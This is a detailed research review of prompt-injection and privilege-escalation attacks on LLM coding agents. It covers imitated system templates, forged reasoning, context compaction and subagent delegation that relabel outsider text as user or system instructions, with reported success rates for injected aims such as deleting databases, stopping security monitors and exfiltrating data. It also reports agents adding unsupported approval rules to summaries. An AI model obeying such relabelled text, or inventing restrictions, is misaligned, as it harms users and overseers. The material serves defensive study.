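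Imitating a system label helps an attacker only if real system labels affect which instructions a model follows. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with harmless conflicts, such as a system message asking for English and a user message asking for French. They combined 100 writing tasks with six such conflicts and tested each combination with either instruction given priority, for 1,200 test cases. They chose requirements that a program could check, so no one had to judge whether the model had obeyed.

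The six models were Qwen-7B, Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. When they received only one of the instructions, they followed it 75–91% of the time. When the two conflicted, they followed only the system instruction in 10–46% of cases on average. Telling the models that they must always follow the system instruction helped most of them, but the best result was only 64%, for GPT-4o on simple prompts. Larger models did not reliably perform better, and GPT-4o-mini did better on average than GPT-4o.

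Geng and colleagues then replaced the roles with claims of social authority. They put both instructions in one user message and attributed them to a chief executive and an intern, to a peer-reviewed article and a personal blog, or to a majority and a minority. They tested three of the six models and measured the "priority adherence ratio":

$$\mathrm{PAR} = \frac{R_1}{R_1 + R_2}$$

$R_1$ is the share of responses that satisfy only the instruction with priority, and $R_2$ is the share that satisfy only the other instruction.

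| Model | System over user | Executive over intern | Article over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Social authority had more influence than the role labels in every comparison. Geng and colleagues suggest that models learn about social rank from vast amounts of human writing, but learn about system and user roles only in later training. Models followed social claims in disagreements within a message more reliably than they followed role labels in disagreements between messages. The experiment never tested a real system message against a user message that claimed to come from an executive, so it doesn't show which one models would follow.

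In *Control Illusion*, Geng and colleagues found that real system labels had little effect, while in *ChatInject*, Chang and colleagues found that imitated labels had a large effect. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the two papers compared different things. Geng and colleagues measured the gap between system and user, which both have some right to give instructions. Chang and colleagues started from tool output, which should have no such right, and user-level authority may be enough for an injected command to work. Geng and colleagues also tested formatting rules in single exchanges, and note that safety rules and agents' actions might behave differently.

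### Hierarchy training and the removal of control tokens

Developers have responded by training models to respect the hierarchy and by trying to keep control tokens out of outside text. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the training approach in 2024. Geng and colleagues credit this training for some of the behavior they observed in the two GPT-4o models. Those models had the highest average obedience of the six, and when they openly noted a conflict, they followed the lower-priority instruction in fewer than 1% of cases. But GPT-4o noted a conflict in only 12% of its responses, and GPT-4o-mini in only 2%.

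Later training has produced better results. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning dataset of conflicting instructions that rewards a model for satisfying the one with the highest priority. GPT-5-Mini trained on this data became significantly more robust to attacks outside the training set, including one that inserts a fake system message and delegates authority to the attacker. On a separate test in which users try to get around a tutor's system instructions, the model's score rose from 0.96 to 0.99.

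Such training risks making a model refuse too much. The trained model's score on a test for needless refusals improved from 0.79 to 1.00, so its robustness doesn't seem to come from excessive refusals.

Ye and colleagues doubt that this kind of training teaches models to perceive roles. They argue that models memorise what attacks look like, and cite work by Nasr and colleagues in which human attackers routinely succeeded against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. *IH-Challenge* doesn't settle this because its held-out tests didn't include attackers who can watch a model's responses and try again, and such attackers are harder to defend against. The held-out attacks came from a fixed method of impersonation, a model that did not adapt to its target and a static collection of human attempts.

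Training that achieves only memorisation also produces false positives. A model that treats every passage resembling its own reasoning as untrustworthy will do the same to its real reasoning, and one that treats every upload request as suspicious will refuse some that come from its user.

Common tokenizers have a setting that keeps control tokens out of outside text by splitting their spelled-out form into ordinary pieces, which doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Every tokenizer in the *Nameless Tokenization* survey offers this setting, but 56.6% still produced control tokens from message text with it on. The setting affects only tokens that the model's publisher has marked as special, and many publishers leave some control tokens unmarked.

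The special tokens that the setting misses are often those that matter most to an agent. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) reports that on Qwen3-8B they include the markers around tool calls, tool results and reasoning. In its comparison, the setting missed tokens on 15 of 19 models, with between 5 and 13 missed in each affected configuration. Llama 3.1, Llama 3.3 and gpt-oss have no tokens of this kind. In Chang and colleagues' tests, adding imitated tool-call markers to an imitated template raised the attack success rate in nine out of ten comparisons. Defenders who turn on the setting should therefore check which tokens it covers on their model.

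Even complete coverage of the markers would stop only exact copies of them. Chang and colleagues report that their attack still worked after they altered the template in ways that would defeat rule-based filters. Forged reasoning depends on style, so it needs no markers.

### Known imitations against newer coding agents

He and colleagues tested published attacks on six coding agents in 2026, as a baseline for their own work on genuine changes of role. Each agent had to set up and launch a to-do application from a project that an outsider controlled. The outsider's text told the agent to run a malicious script, and the agents could execute commands without approval. The tests covered 13 objectives, such as stealing a password or deleting a database, with ten attempts per method. The table gives the number of objectives achieved.

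| Agent | Model | Presented as a required check | Forged reasoning | Imitated template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen Code | Qwen3.7 Max | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi | Kimi 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Imitated templates and forged reasoning both failed completely on five of the six agents. He and colleagues write that all the models rejected the forged reasoning, but their results include four objectives achieved with it on Gemini CLI. A plain instruction presented as a required security check achieved more on Gemini CLI than either imitation, and it was the only method that achieved anything on Qwen Code or OpenCode. In *ChatInject*, by contrast, the imitated template beat plain text on every model.

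These results are good evidence that copying a published technique no longer works on most of these agents, at least for tasks like these, but weaker evidence that the models now identify speakers correctly. The malicious code was visible, and models often refused because they recognised what it would do. Such a refusal would protect the user even if the model had misidentified the speaker. Kimi said the fake template markup was the means of attack, which could show a better grasp of roles or just familiarity with a known trick. Ye and colleagues had predicted that safety training would teach models to recognise forged reasoning without removing their underlying confusion about who is speaking.

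The number of attempts also limits what a zero can show. If each objective had ten independent attempts, ten failures would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 26\%$$

for that objective. Pooling all 130 attempts on one agent brings the limit down to about 2%, but only by assuming that every objective is equally difficult. Neither figure applies to an attacker who changes the text after each failure. Comparisons with the earlier studies are also uncertain, because the models, harnesses and tasks all changed together.

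Role probes could help distinguish between the explanations. Kimi 3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have open weights, so researchers could measure whether the models still internally represent outside text as user text when it imitates a user's style. If they do, the models are refusing these attacks for other reasons, and an unfamiliar imitation might still succeed.

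## How text from earlier turns influences later decisions

Text can affect a decision many rounds after the model first reads it, because the harness keeps it in the context and the model builds on it, whereas an imitated system message has to deceive the model when the model reads it. Some researchers go further and claim that an outsider's text gains authority turn by turn as the model interprets it, acts on the interpretation and then relies on its own earlier work. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, asks at what point an inferred intent starts to "function as authority". *Parallax* (2026), a proposed security design for agents, cites research in which agents with long conversation histories were significantly more vulnerable to gradual manipulation.

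But a long session could be riskier simply because the agent reads more outside text, which gives the attacker more chances.

### More chances or more authority

Suppose an agent meets an injected instruction in every turn and obeys it with probability $p$. If the turns are independent and $p$ never changes, the probability of at least one success in $n$ turns is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each turn independently has a $p = 0.02$ chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in $n = 30$ turns is $1 - 0.98^{30}$, or about 45%. The agent is no more likely to fail in turn 30 than in turn 1, so a higher failure rate in long sessions doesn't show that authority has grown.

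The 45% figure also holds only if the turns are independent. If one agent in fifty always obeys and the others never do, the average success rate is still 2% per turn, but after 30 turns the attacker has succeeded against only 2% of agents.

Researchers can look for growth in the influence of earlier text by measuring how often escalation succeeds in each turn among agents that have not yet allowed it. A steady rate suggests that each turn is just another chance to succeed, while a rising rate suggests that the influence of earlier turns accumulates. This measure can mislead because the most vulnerable agents fail early. Those that remain are more resistant, so the group's rate can fall even as each of them becomes easier to influence.

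A better experiment would stop an agent partway through a task, save its context and files, and give the same final instruction to two copies of the agent. One copy would keep the earlier outside text, and the other would have neutral text of equal length in its place. The model, task, permissions and number of exposures would stay the same. A third copy could keep the outside text with a clear statement of its source, to test whether the text influences the agent through its content or because the agent wrongly treats it as authoritative.

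Researchers also have to check that the agent saw each attack they count. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) found that a defect in one benchmark dropped 91% of attack texts before they reached the agent, but the benchmark still counted each as a trial. An attack that worked 10% of the time when the agent saw it would appear to work about 0.9% of the time.

### Outside text in the model's own words

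Earlier text can influence a later decision in at least three ways. The model may restate the text, build it into a plan, or read a false record that someone has already agreed to it.

When a model restates content from a web page in an assistant turn, the restatement may not name the page as its source. Schwarz reports related effects in August and September 2025 tests of four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some directives persisted in the conversation and took effect again after a harmless later message. These tests used only text, without tools, so they can't show what an agent would have done.

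In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Wenhui Chu (2026) followed agents through synthetic office and coding tasks with no attacker. Each task had a ledger of permitted actions, and partway through, the agent wrote a summary for a successor that would finish the work. In 64 development cases, the summary contained a restriction that the ledger did not support, usually that an action needed approval. In 46 of these, the agent's earlier reasoning had already connected the action with approval, often as a guess that the summary then presented as a requirement.

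Chu found this pattern after the fact by matching words, so it doesn't prove that the guess caused the restriction. The system prompt also contained a vague statement that some actions needed approval. When Chu replaced it with one specifying where such requirements come from, unsupported restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8% of development summaries, and from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks. Restatement had made these agents more cautious than their instructions required, so a statement can gain authority this way without giving the agent more freedom.

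### Outside text in a plan

*PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) studied a system of three agents that all run on the same model. A Planner divides the user's goal into steps, an Executor carries them out and a Critic judges whether the work still serves the goal. Wang added one piece of outside text to the Planner's context before it wrote the plan. The text was meant to replace the goal, reorder the steps, supply false facts or redefine the agent's role. The experiment covered nine models, four tasks and 3,479 episodes.

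Wang measures the spread of an injection as the share of the plan's $n$ steps that differ from a clean plan:

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[s_i \neq s_i^*]$$

Here $s_i$ is a step in the attacked plan and $s_i^*$ is the matching step in the clean one. Wang argues that text injected into a single tool result can change only one step, so $\kappa \leq 1/n$, while text injected before planning can change every step. That limit would hold only if later steps ignored earlier results, which they don't in an agent loop. Wang is right, though, that a corrupted plan can direct every later step without any more outside text. The injected text doesn't need to gain authority for this to happen, because the later steps follow from the one decision it influenced.

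GPT-5 had the highest reported attack success rate, averaging 68% and ranging from 40% for false facts to 90% for a replaced goal. DeepSeek-R1's rate was zero, and its plans did not change. *PlanFlip* counts an attack as successful when the Critic reports that the work has drifted or is unsafe, so a high rate may reflect a Critic that detects problems well as much as a vulnerable Planner. A low rate is also ambiguous, because a Critic can miss a changed plan. The rates are therefore uncertain evidence for Wang's conclusion that more capable models are more vulnerable.

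Comparing the plans directly is more informative than comparing success rates. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B had success rates close to zero, yet their attacked plans differed from the clean ones by up to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two judging models gave the clean plans full marks for serving the user's goal, but the attacked plans scored 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama. One of the judges was Llama-3.3-70B itself, so they were not fully independent. Each episode had only one injection and one plan, so *PlanFlip* can't distinguish text gaining authority over several turns from text having repeated chances to influence the agent.

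### A false record of agreement

Chang and colleagues tested forged dialogues as well as the single forged instructions described earlier. For each malicious instruction, GPT-4.1 wrote a seven-turn conversation in which an assistant agrees to carry it out. The table shows how many percentage points the attack success rate changed when this dialogue replaced the single instruction.

| Model | InjecAgent, plain text | InjecAgent, imitated template | AgentDojo, plain text | AgentDojo, imitated template |
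|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | +2.2 | +26.5 | +43.4 | +25.7 |
| GPT-oss | +0.1 | +2.7 | +3.3 | +4.1 |
| Llama-4 | −33.5 | +8.9 | +0.8 | −6.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | +0.1 | +14.2 | +17.2 | +27.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | +1.5 | −6.4 | +6.4 | −15.4 |
| Grok-2 | −14.9 | −7.3 | +17.6 | +5.4 |
| Average | −7.4 | +6.4 | +14.8 | +6.9 |

The dialogue made attacks more successful on average in three of the four conditions, but with imitated templates it made attacks on Kimi-K2 less successful on both benchmarks. Extra attempts can't explain the gains, because the whole conversation arrives in one tool result. The gains also can't be attributed to growing authority alone, because the dialogue adds length, justification and a record of consent.

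Chang and colleagues also varied the number of turns in the dialogue. The success rate stayed roughly level as the dialogue grew longer, although the agents completed fewer of the user's own tasks. If each turn had added authority, the success rate should have risen.

A false record can strongly affect later decisions without any build-up. To check the method, Chu planted a false approval in agents' summaries and ran the successor agents from the same saved point. The successors took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs, but in only one run when neutral text replaced the approval.

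### Attacks spread over several steps

StepJack (Zhan et al., August 2026) spreads an attack over several of the agent's actions. According to *Conartist* (2026), which adapted StepJack for comparison with its own method, it divides a harmful goal into steps that look harmless individually and selects the version that best preserves the goal. In the adapted tests, the attacker's text was in place before the agent started, so the attacker could not respond to what the agent did.

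An attack like this succeeds only if every step works, so the repeated-chances formula doesn't apply. If an agent follows each of five steps with probability 0.9, independently, the whole attack succeeds with probability $0.9^5$, or about 59%. Splitting the goal into more steps makes success less likely unless the agent is much more likely to accept each smaller step.

To show that authority had grown, researchers would have to present the last step with and without the earlier ones and find that the agent accepts it more often after them. A high success rate would not be enough, since the agent might judge every step separately and see no reason to refuse. Even if the agent did accept the last step more often, this could be due to its tendency to continue on its current path and focus on recent text, which *WebTrap* (2026), a multi-step attack on browser agents, relies on.

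Newer models may resist known attacks of this kind. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* reports no successes in 140 multi-step attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. With a sample of this size, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. The attacks were also handwritten versions of published techniques, and an attacker who adapts to these models might do better.

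### Summaries of long sessions

A long session eventually fills the context. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that the harness sends the conversation to a model with a fixed request for a summary, and the summary replaces the history in later rounds. Developers call this compaction. A single summary message can restate outside text, turn it into a plan and record an agreement that never happened.

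Codex's summary request, reproduced in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), covers progress, decisions, constraints, preferences and next steps, but not the source of each statement. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 such requests and found that most cover decisions and next steps. Without sources, the agent that continues from the summary can't tell a plan invented by the summarising model from a fact learned from the environment.

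Compaction can also put text from other sources into a user message. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and in every one the harness inserted the summary as a user message. They studied how this affects Progent, a defence that derives a list of permitted actions from the user's latest message and blocks all others. In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and a transaction record contains an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment. The summary then lists the payment as unfinished work, and Progent permits it in the next turn.

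To isolate the cause, Fei and colleagues kept the tasks, the earlier conversation and the follow-up request the same, and changed only what Progent read as the user's message.

| What Progent read | New permissions added | Attacker's account named | Attacker's payment allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up request only | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| User's original request, repeated | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
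| Summary without the injected text | 9 of 16 | 0 of 16 | Not scored |
| Full summary | 21 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

The same summary had no effect when the researchers supplied it as a tool result. Progent doesn't read tool results when it first derives its list, so this doesn't show that a model would give them less weight. The attacker's text gained authority in one step, when the harness put the summary where the user's words were supposed to go. In a wider test, injections succeeded in 31 of 100 cases with Progent after compaction, compared with 33 with no defence.

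The summary's wording also affects whether Progent's new list names the attacker's account. Gemini CLI's summaries described the transfer as blocked, and the list named the account in 3 of the 20 cases where the summary had kept it. OpenHands described the transfer as pending work, and the list named the account in 9 of 11. Adding one sentence that warned of a possible injection reduced that rate from 61% to 39%.

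Warnings like this have a limit that better summaries can't remove. Let $p_L$ be the probability that a system permits an action based on a genuine record, and $p_A$ the probability when an attacker wrote the record. Fei and colleagues prove that, for any system that sees only text and not who wrote it,

$$p_L - p_A \leq \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

$P_L$ and $P_A$ are the distributions of the text the system reads in the two cases. $\mathrm{TV}$ is their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If a forged notice is indistinguishable from a genuine one, this distance is zero and the system must permit both equally often.

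The summarising models that Fei and colleagues tested usually flagged injected instructions but rarely flagged false data. In one test, the user had stated whom to pay, but a notice from an outsider listed a different account. After compaction, the permissions allowed payment to the outsider's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another. The permissions never allowed this payment when the same models read the user's own words. Fei and colleagues therefore let the agent read the summary but give Progent only authenticated copies of the user's messages. With this change, no attacker action succeeded in 40 test episodes.

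False approvals also appear without an attacker, though rarely. Chu found them in 0.1% of summaries from Qwen3-8B and 1.3% from gpt-oss-20b. Of 42 cases on held-out tasks, 21 followed a comment by someone with no right to approve the action, and 18 followed an approval that the approver had withdrawn. Replacing the false approvals with neutral text reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, while editing other sentences instead resulted in 25. Chu combined these runs after seeing earlier results. A later set showed a smaller fall, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs, which was not statistically significant.

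Successors that received the full history took unauthorised actions in none of the 120 runs and in 4 of the later 48. The full history was longer than the summaries other successors received, but it included the withdrawals and showed who had made each comment.

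## When agent software gives untrusted text a higher role

When a harness compacts a conversation and inserts the summary as a user message, any outside text in the summary gets a genuine user label. Compaction is one form of context reconstruction, in which the harness builds a new context from existing text. A harness also does this when it starts a subagent, resumes a long-running goal, runs a scheduled task or loads an installed instruction file. Each time, it must choose a message role for text that already had one, and the new role may be higher than the old.

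In context reconstruction, the harness puts an outsider's words in a real user or system message, so even a model that follows the instruction hierarchy perfectly will give them the authority of that role. An imitated system message, by contrast, works only if the tokenizer or the model wrongly treats it as real. Removing control tokens doesn't prevent context reconstruction from raising the text's role, since the text need not contain any. Training the model to trust role labels over the style of the text doesn't help either, because the label is wrong.

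The model may still refuse a harmful instruction in relabelled text. Vendors train models to follow the hierarchy, which determines whose instructions count, but also to refuse harmful requests from real users. Experiments on relabelled text therefore measure the effects of both kinds of training at once.

### One sentence on its way from tool level to user level

He and colleagues extend their notation to follow a text from one context to the next. They add the step $\tau$ to the level that the harness assigns, which becomes $P_{\mathrm{har}}^{(\tau)}(c)$, while the origin level $P(c)$ stays fixed. A context is a sequence of pairs, each consisting of a level and the content presented at that level:

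$$C_\tau = \langle P_{\mathrm{har}}^{(\tau)}(c_1), c_1\rangle \oplus \cdots \oplus \langle P_{\mathrm{har}}^{(\tau)}(c_n), c_n\rangle$$

The sign $\oplus$ joins the pairs in the order in which the model receives them. If operations $R_1, \ldots, R_k$ carry $c$ through successive contexts, its history is

$$\langle P(c), c\rangle \xrightarrow{R_1} \langle P_{\mathrm{har}}^{(1)}(c), c\rangle \xrightarrow{R_2} \cdots \xrightarrow{R_k} \langle P_{\mathrm{har}}^{(k)}(c), c\rangle$$

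and escalation has occurred if $P_{\mathrm{har}}^{(k)}(c) > P(c)$.

Suppose the programmer who wants to run the tests uses a stranger's package, and the package's documentation states that the test data must be regenerated first. The main agent opens the documentation, and the sentence enters its context as a tool result, so $P(c)$ is "tool". The main agent then decides to hand the test run to a subagent and copies the sentence into the task description. When the harness starts the subagent, it presents the whole description as a user message:

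$$\langle \mathrm{tool}, c\rangle \xrightarrow{R_{\mathrm{delegate}}} \langle \mathrm{user}, c\rangle$$

The subagent receives only the pair on the right. It would have received an identical message if the programmer had asked for the test data to be regenerated and the main agent had passed on the request in the same words. As with the forged records that Fei and colleagues analysed, no training could help the model tell the two cases apart, and only a harness that recorded the text's origin could do so.

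The notation omits the step between the two contexts, in which the main agent's model wrote the task description. He and colleagues assign no level to a model's own output. If the model copied the sentence word for word, $c$ clearly appears in both contexts, and its levels can be compared directly. If the model paraphrased the sentence or merged it with the user's request, someone must first judge whether the result is still $c$. The model might also have concluded independently that the test data were out of date, in which case the instruction is the main agent's own and user level may be appropriate.

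### Where the harness loses the source

He et al. describe five ways that tool-level text can gain a higher role. The first three raise it to user level. An installed subagent raises it to system level, and a skill, which is a short instruction file for a particular kind of task, can do both.

| Mechanism | What the harness does | New level | What the receiving model can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
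| Task for a subagent | Puts the main agent's message into a new context | User | Which parts the main agent copied from outside |
| Persistent goal | Sends the stored goal again when a turn ends without completing it | User | Who proposed the goal |
| Scheduled task | Sends a stored prompt at a set time | User | What the agent was reading when it created the task |
| Installed subagent | Loads a definition file as the subagent's system prompt | System-effective | Who wrote the file |
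| Installed skill | Loads the description as configuration, and the full text when the agent uses the skill | System-effective, then user | Who wrote the skill |

The first of these is an ordinary part of how coding agents work. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a page of the Claude Code documentation, a subagent normally starts with a fresh context. It doesn't see the conversation or the files the main agent has read, and works from the main agent's summary of the task. Developers use subagents partly to keep long outputs out of the main conversation, but the fresh context also leaves out the tool results that would show where a sentence in the summary came from. In Claude Code a subagent can start subagents of its own, down to a fifth level, and at each level a model rewrites the task. Claude Code also offers a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation and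 can therefore check the original tool result.

The main agent's message has authority by design, because a subagent that gave the main agent's requests no weight would be useless. Under Anthropic's constitution, a Claude model directing subagents acts as their operator, user, or both, while anything the subagents return counts only as conversational input. But a single label covers the whole message, including whatever the main agent copied into it.

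Delegation also doesn't show that the user wanted it. According to OpenAI's current documentation, Codex may delegate when the user directly asks for it or when applicable project or skill instructions call for it.

Persistent goals and scheduled tasks make the source of stored text harder to trace, because the harness may send the text back many turns after the tool result it came from. In Codex, the agent can create both with a tool call, so it can turn something it has read into a later user message. In Qwen Code, and in the plugin that adds goals to Gemini CLI, only the user can set a goal, so an outsider would have to persuade the user to set it. Qwen Code's harness also sends a reminder that a goal exists instead of the goal's text. The agent then fetches the text with a tool call, so it comes back as tool output and never becomes a user message.

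Untrusted text can gain the most authority through an installed subagent. Every custom agent file for Codex must contain a developer instructions field, and OpenAI says Codex loads the file as a configuration layer for the sessions it starts. In Claude Code, the body of the file becomes the subagent's system prompt. The subagent receives that text and a few details about its environment, but not the full Claude Code system prompt, so the file's author writes most of the subagent's highest-ranking instructions. Text that takes effect at the system level may still be unable to override the harness's core system prompt.

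Agent software can give text a higher role without giving it wider permissions. For example, Claude Code ignores any permission mode set in a plugin subagent's file. The file's author still gains instruction privilege, because the text becomes a system prompt, but can't use the permission mode setting to expand what the subagent is allowed to do.

### The experiment on six coding agents

In August 2026, He and colleagues measured how often relabelled text leads to harm. They reused the six agents, to-do application and 13 objectives from their baseline tests, in which published tool-level attacks had mostly failed. All the outsider's text again had to enter at tool level, and the harmful code stayed readable. They allowed up to ten attempts for each agent and objective, and in the main condition the harness again executed every tool call without asking anyone for approval.

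The tool-to-user attack, which relied on the main agent passing a task to a subagent, achieved all 13 objectives on all six agents. The baseline attacks succeeded in nine of these 78 combinations, seven of them on Gemini CLI. The table gives the results without permission review. Its last column comes from a separate test, in which an installed subagent's system prompt openly stated the harmful aim.

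| Agent | Mean attempts per objective | Success per attempt | Success once the text had risen to user level | Objectives reached with the aim stated at system level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.15 | 31.7% | 100% | 0 of 13 |
| Codex | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 7 of 13 |
| Gemini CLI | 1.62 | 61.7% | 96.2% | 8 of 13 |
| Qwen Code | 1.62 | 61.7% | 100% | 11 of 13 |
| Kimi | 1.54 | 64.9% | 96.2% | 7 of 13 |
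| OpenCode | 1.38 | 72.5% | 96.2% | 13 of 13 |

The per-attempt success rates are more informative than the perfect score. Each objective has exactly one recorded success, so the researchers seem to have stopped testing each objective after the first success. At Claude Code's rate of 31.7%, ten independent attempts would include at least one success about 98% of the time. With ten attempts at each objective, an attack that fails two times in three will therefore usually reach all 13.

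Multiplying the averages by 13 gives roughly 134 attempts, 81 cases in which the text rose to user level and 78 successes. About 53 attempts failed before any relabelling, 28 of them on Claude Code, and only three failed afterwards. Nearly all the resistance came from the main agents, which read the outsider's text as tool output and often didn't pass the task on. Subagents in Kimi, OpenCode and Gemini CLI occasionally inspected the code and asked the user to confirm. One Claude Code subagent deleted the application's database, then warned the user and asked whether this was intended.

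He and colleagues also tested scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and persistent goals in Codex, to find out whether the problem was specific to subagents. All 13 objectives succeeded in each case, but the researchers give no per-attempt rates for these tests. They describe skills as a further route but report no trials of them. Three of the agents offer automatic permission review, in which a second model decides whether to allow an action. That model used the same mistaken labels when it judged what the user had authorised.

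The tool-to-system attack began with a tool-to-user escalation that led the agent to install a subagent written by the outsider. Later, when the user asked to start the application, the main agent gave the job to that subagent, whose system prompt contained an instruction to add something harmful. With the aim stated openly, the attack succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations: 46 of the 78 in the table, and 9 of another 39 with permission review switched on.

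Claude Code refused every time. It treated the requested change as unrelated to starting the application, but never called the instruction malicious. It applied something like Ji and colleagues' test of whether the task needs the action, and that test doesn't depend on the text's role.

The other five agents all carried out five of the objectives, including deleting the local database and stopping a security monitor. Only OpenCode, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would copy data from a remote host and send it out. The agents seem to have been more willing to do things that resemble routine administration than to commit obvious theft, even when the instructions had the same level of authority.

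In a second version, the system prompt didn't reveal the harmful aim. Every objective then succeeded on every agent, with per-attempt rates between 65% and 100% without review. This is weak evidence about the effect of authority, because an agent that doesn't notice the harm has no reason to refuse.

### How much of the effect comes from the role

He and colleagues attribute the results to the change of role, and illustrate this with two trials on Codex running GPT-5.5. A file from an outsider contained a request to start a server with an obvious back door. In one trial, the main agent received the request as tool output, inspected the server, recognised the back door and declined. In the other, it passed the request to a subagent, which received it as a user message and started the server.

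The same model made opposite decisions, but its context changed along with the role of the request. The main agent had looked at the server's code, whereas the subagent began with an empty context and ran the code immediately. A subagent might also have run it if the request had been labelled as tool output, because it had seen nothing suspicious. To separate these explanations, researchers could give a subagent the same request in a tool result, or in a user message that names the file the request came from. He and colleagues report neither condition.

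The tests that stated the harmful aim openly are better evidence that the role matters, because missing context can't explain their 46 successes. OpenCode completed 13 objectives, up from one at baseline, and Codex completed seven, up from none. Some of the gain could still come from the different wording and task, but a model that reads a harmful instruction and follows it is at least giving the instruction a good deal of weight.

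Claude Code is the exception, because what the text revealed mattered more than its role. Its subagents carried out all 13 objectives when the task came as a user message, but none when a higher-ranking system prompt stated the aim openly.

The 13 objectives also make the tool-to-user evidence look broader than it is. They all used the same route and differed mainly in what the harmful program did, which hardly affects the outcome if a subagent runs the program without reading it. In that case, the 78 combinations of agent and objective are closer to six tests, one for each agent. Each agent also ran only one model, so the results can't separate a weakness of the harness from a weakness of the model.

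The researchers also adapted the outsider's text. They gave five agents one form of the instruction that led to delegation, and gave Claude Code another because it was more likely to refuse the first. A real attacker could do the same, so this is a reasonable way to find out whether an attack is possible. But because Claude Code's 31.7% comes from text designed for it, the results are a poor basis for ranking products.

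It is unknown how far the rates carry over to ordinary work, because the only application was a small to-do list in a project that the outsider controlled. Most programmers work on larger projects, where an outsider might control a single package, and they often keep approval prompts switched on. The tool-to-system attack also had a demanding first stage, because the agent had to run the outsider's installation program before anything could rise to system level. An outsider whose program is already running on the machine can do plenty of damage without a subagent, but the installed subagent adds persistence because it continues to affect later requests.

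*When Context Gets Root* is a preprint and shows some signs of haste. The text gives a 100% success rate for the concealed version of the system-level attack on Claude Code, but the paper's table lists 13 successes in 15 attempts, or 86.7%. One passage still has a placeholder where a citation should be. Neither error affects the main finding, which is based on the roles the harnesses assigned. Readers can check those roles in the captured requests and, for five of the six harnesses, in published source code.

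### Responses from vendors and other researchers

The version of Claude Code that He and colleagues tested already limited the authority of messages between agents. Anthropic documents that a subagent treats messages from the agent that launched it as normal task direction, within the subagent's own permission settings. Messages from agents don't count as the user's approval of a pending prompt and can't change the permission settings. These rules stop relabelled text that has gained instruction privilege from also gaining execution permission. They couldn't help in the full-access tests, because the harness asked for no approvals.

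That version also introduced a scan of each subagent's final report. If the report contains text that imitates Claude Code's own messages, the harness alters that text so that it reads as ordinary text. It also puts a warning line above some kinds of suspicious content. The scan protects the main agent from text in a subagent's report, but in a tool-to-user escalation the text travels from the main agent to the subagent. Anthropic cautions that the scan doesn't determine whether content is malicious.

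He and colleagues don't mention notifying the vendors. Li and colleagues, whose wider survey independently found harnesses that raise the role of outside text, reported their attacks to every affected vendor or maintainer. They write that versions of Codex and Gemini CLI released since then mitigate the threats. The August experiment used later releases of both products than the survey did, and its attacks still achieved every objective. It is unclear whether those releases included the mitigations, and a mitigation for one attack route might not block another.

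*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a literature survey from October 2026, supports the claim that harnesses promote outside text, but its trials used different attacks, so it can't confirm the success rates. It also accepts the main argument that privilege escalation can occur without the receiving model confusing roles or breaking the hierarchy it sees. The survey groups this problem with a failure of agent memory in which condensing a stored note removes a restriction on how the agent may use the note's source. In both cases, according to the survey, a role is lost over time.

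No other team appears to have repeated the experiment. Most of the harnesses are open source, so a team repeating it could change only the role that a harness gives a delegated task.

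## Instructions that are stored and loaded again

Text that an agent saves to disk can be loaded again in every later session, even if nobody reopens the web page or package it came from, whereas a task handed to a subagent normally matters only until the subagent finishes. Many agents keep notes on the user's preferences and a project's rules in memory files, which the harness loads when a session starts so that the user doesn't have to repeat them.

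### Scope and role

The scope of a stored text is how long and how widely the harness loads it. Li and colleagues treat scope as separate from role. They call any place from which the harness takes text for the context a context source, and describe source $S_k$ by its content, role and scope:

$$S_k = (s_k, \rho_k, \sigma_k), \qquad \sigma_{\mathrm{session}} < \sigma_{\mathrm{project}} < \sigma_{\mathrm{user}}$$

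The agent loses session text when it restarts. It reloads project text whenever it starts in the same project, and user text whenever it starts in any of the user's projects. When an outsider's text moves from $S_j$ to $S_k$, its role rises if $\rho_j < \rho_k$ and its scope rises if $\sigma_j < \sigma_k$, and either can happen without the other.

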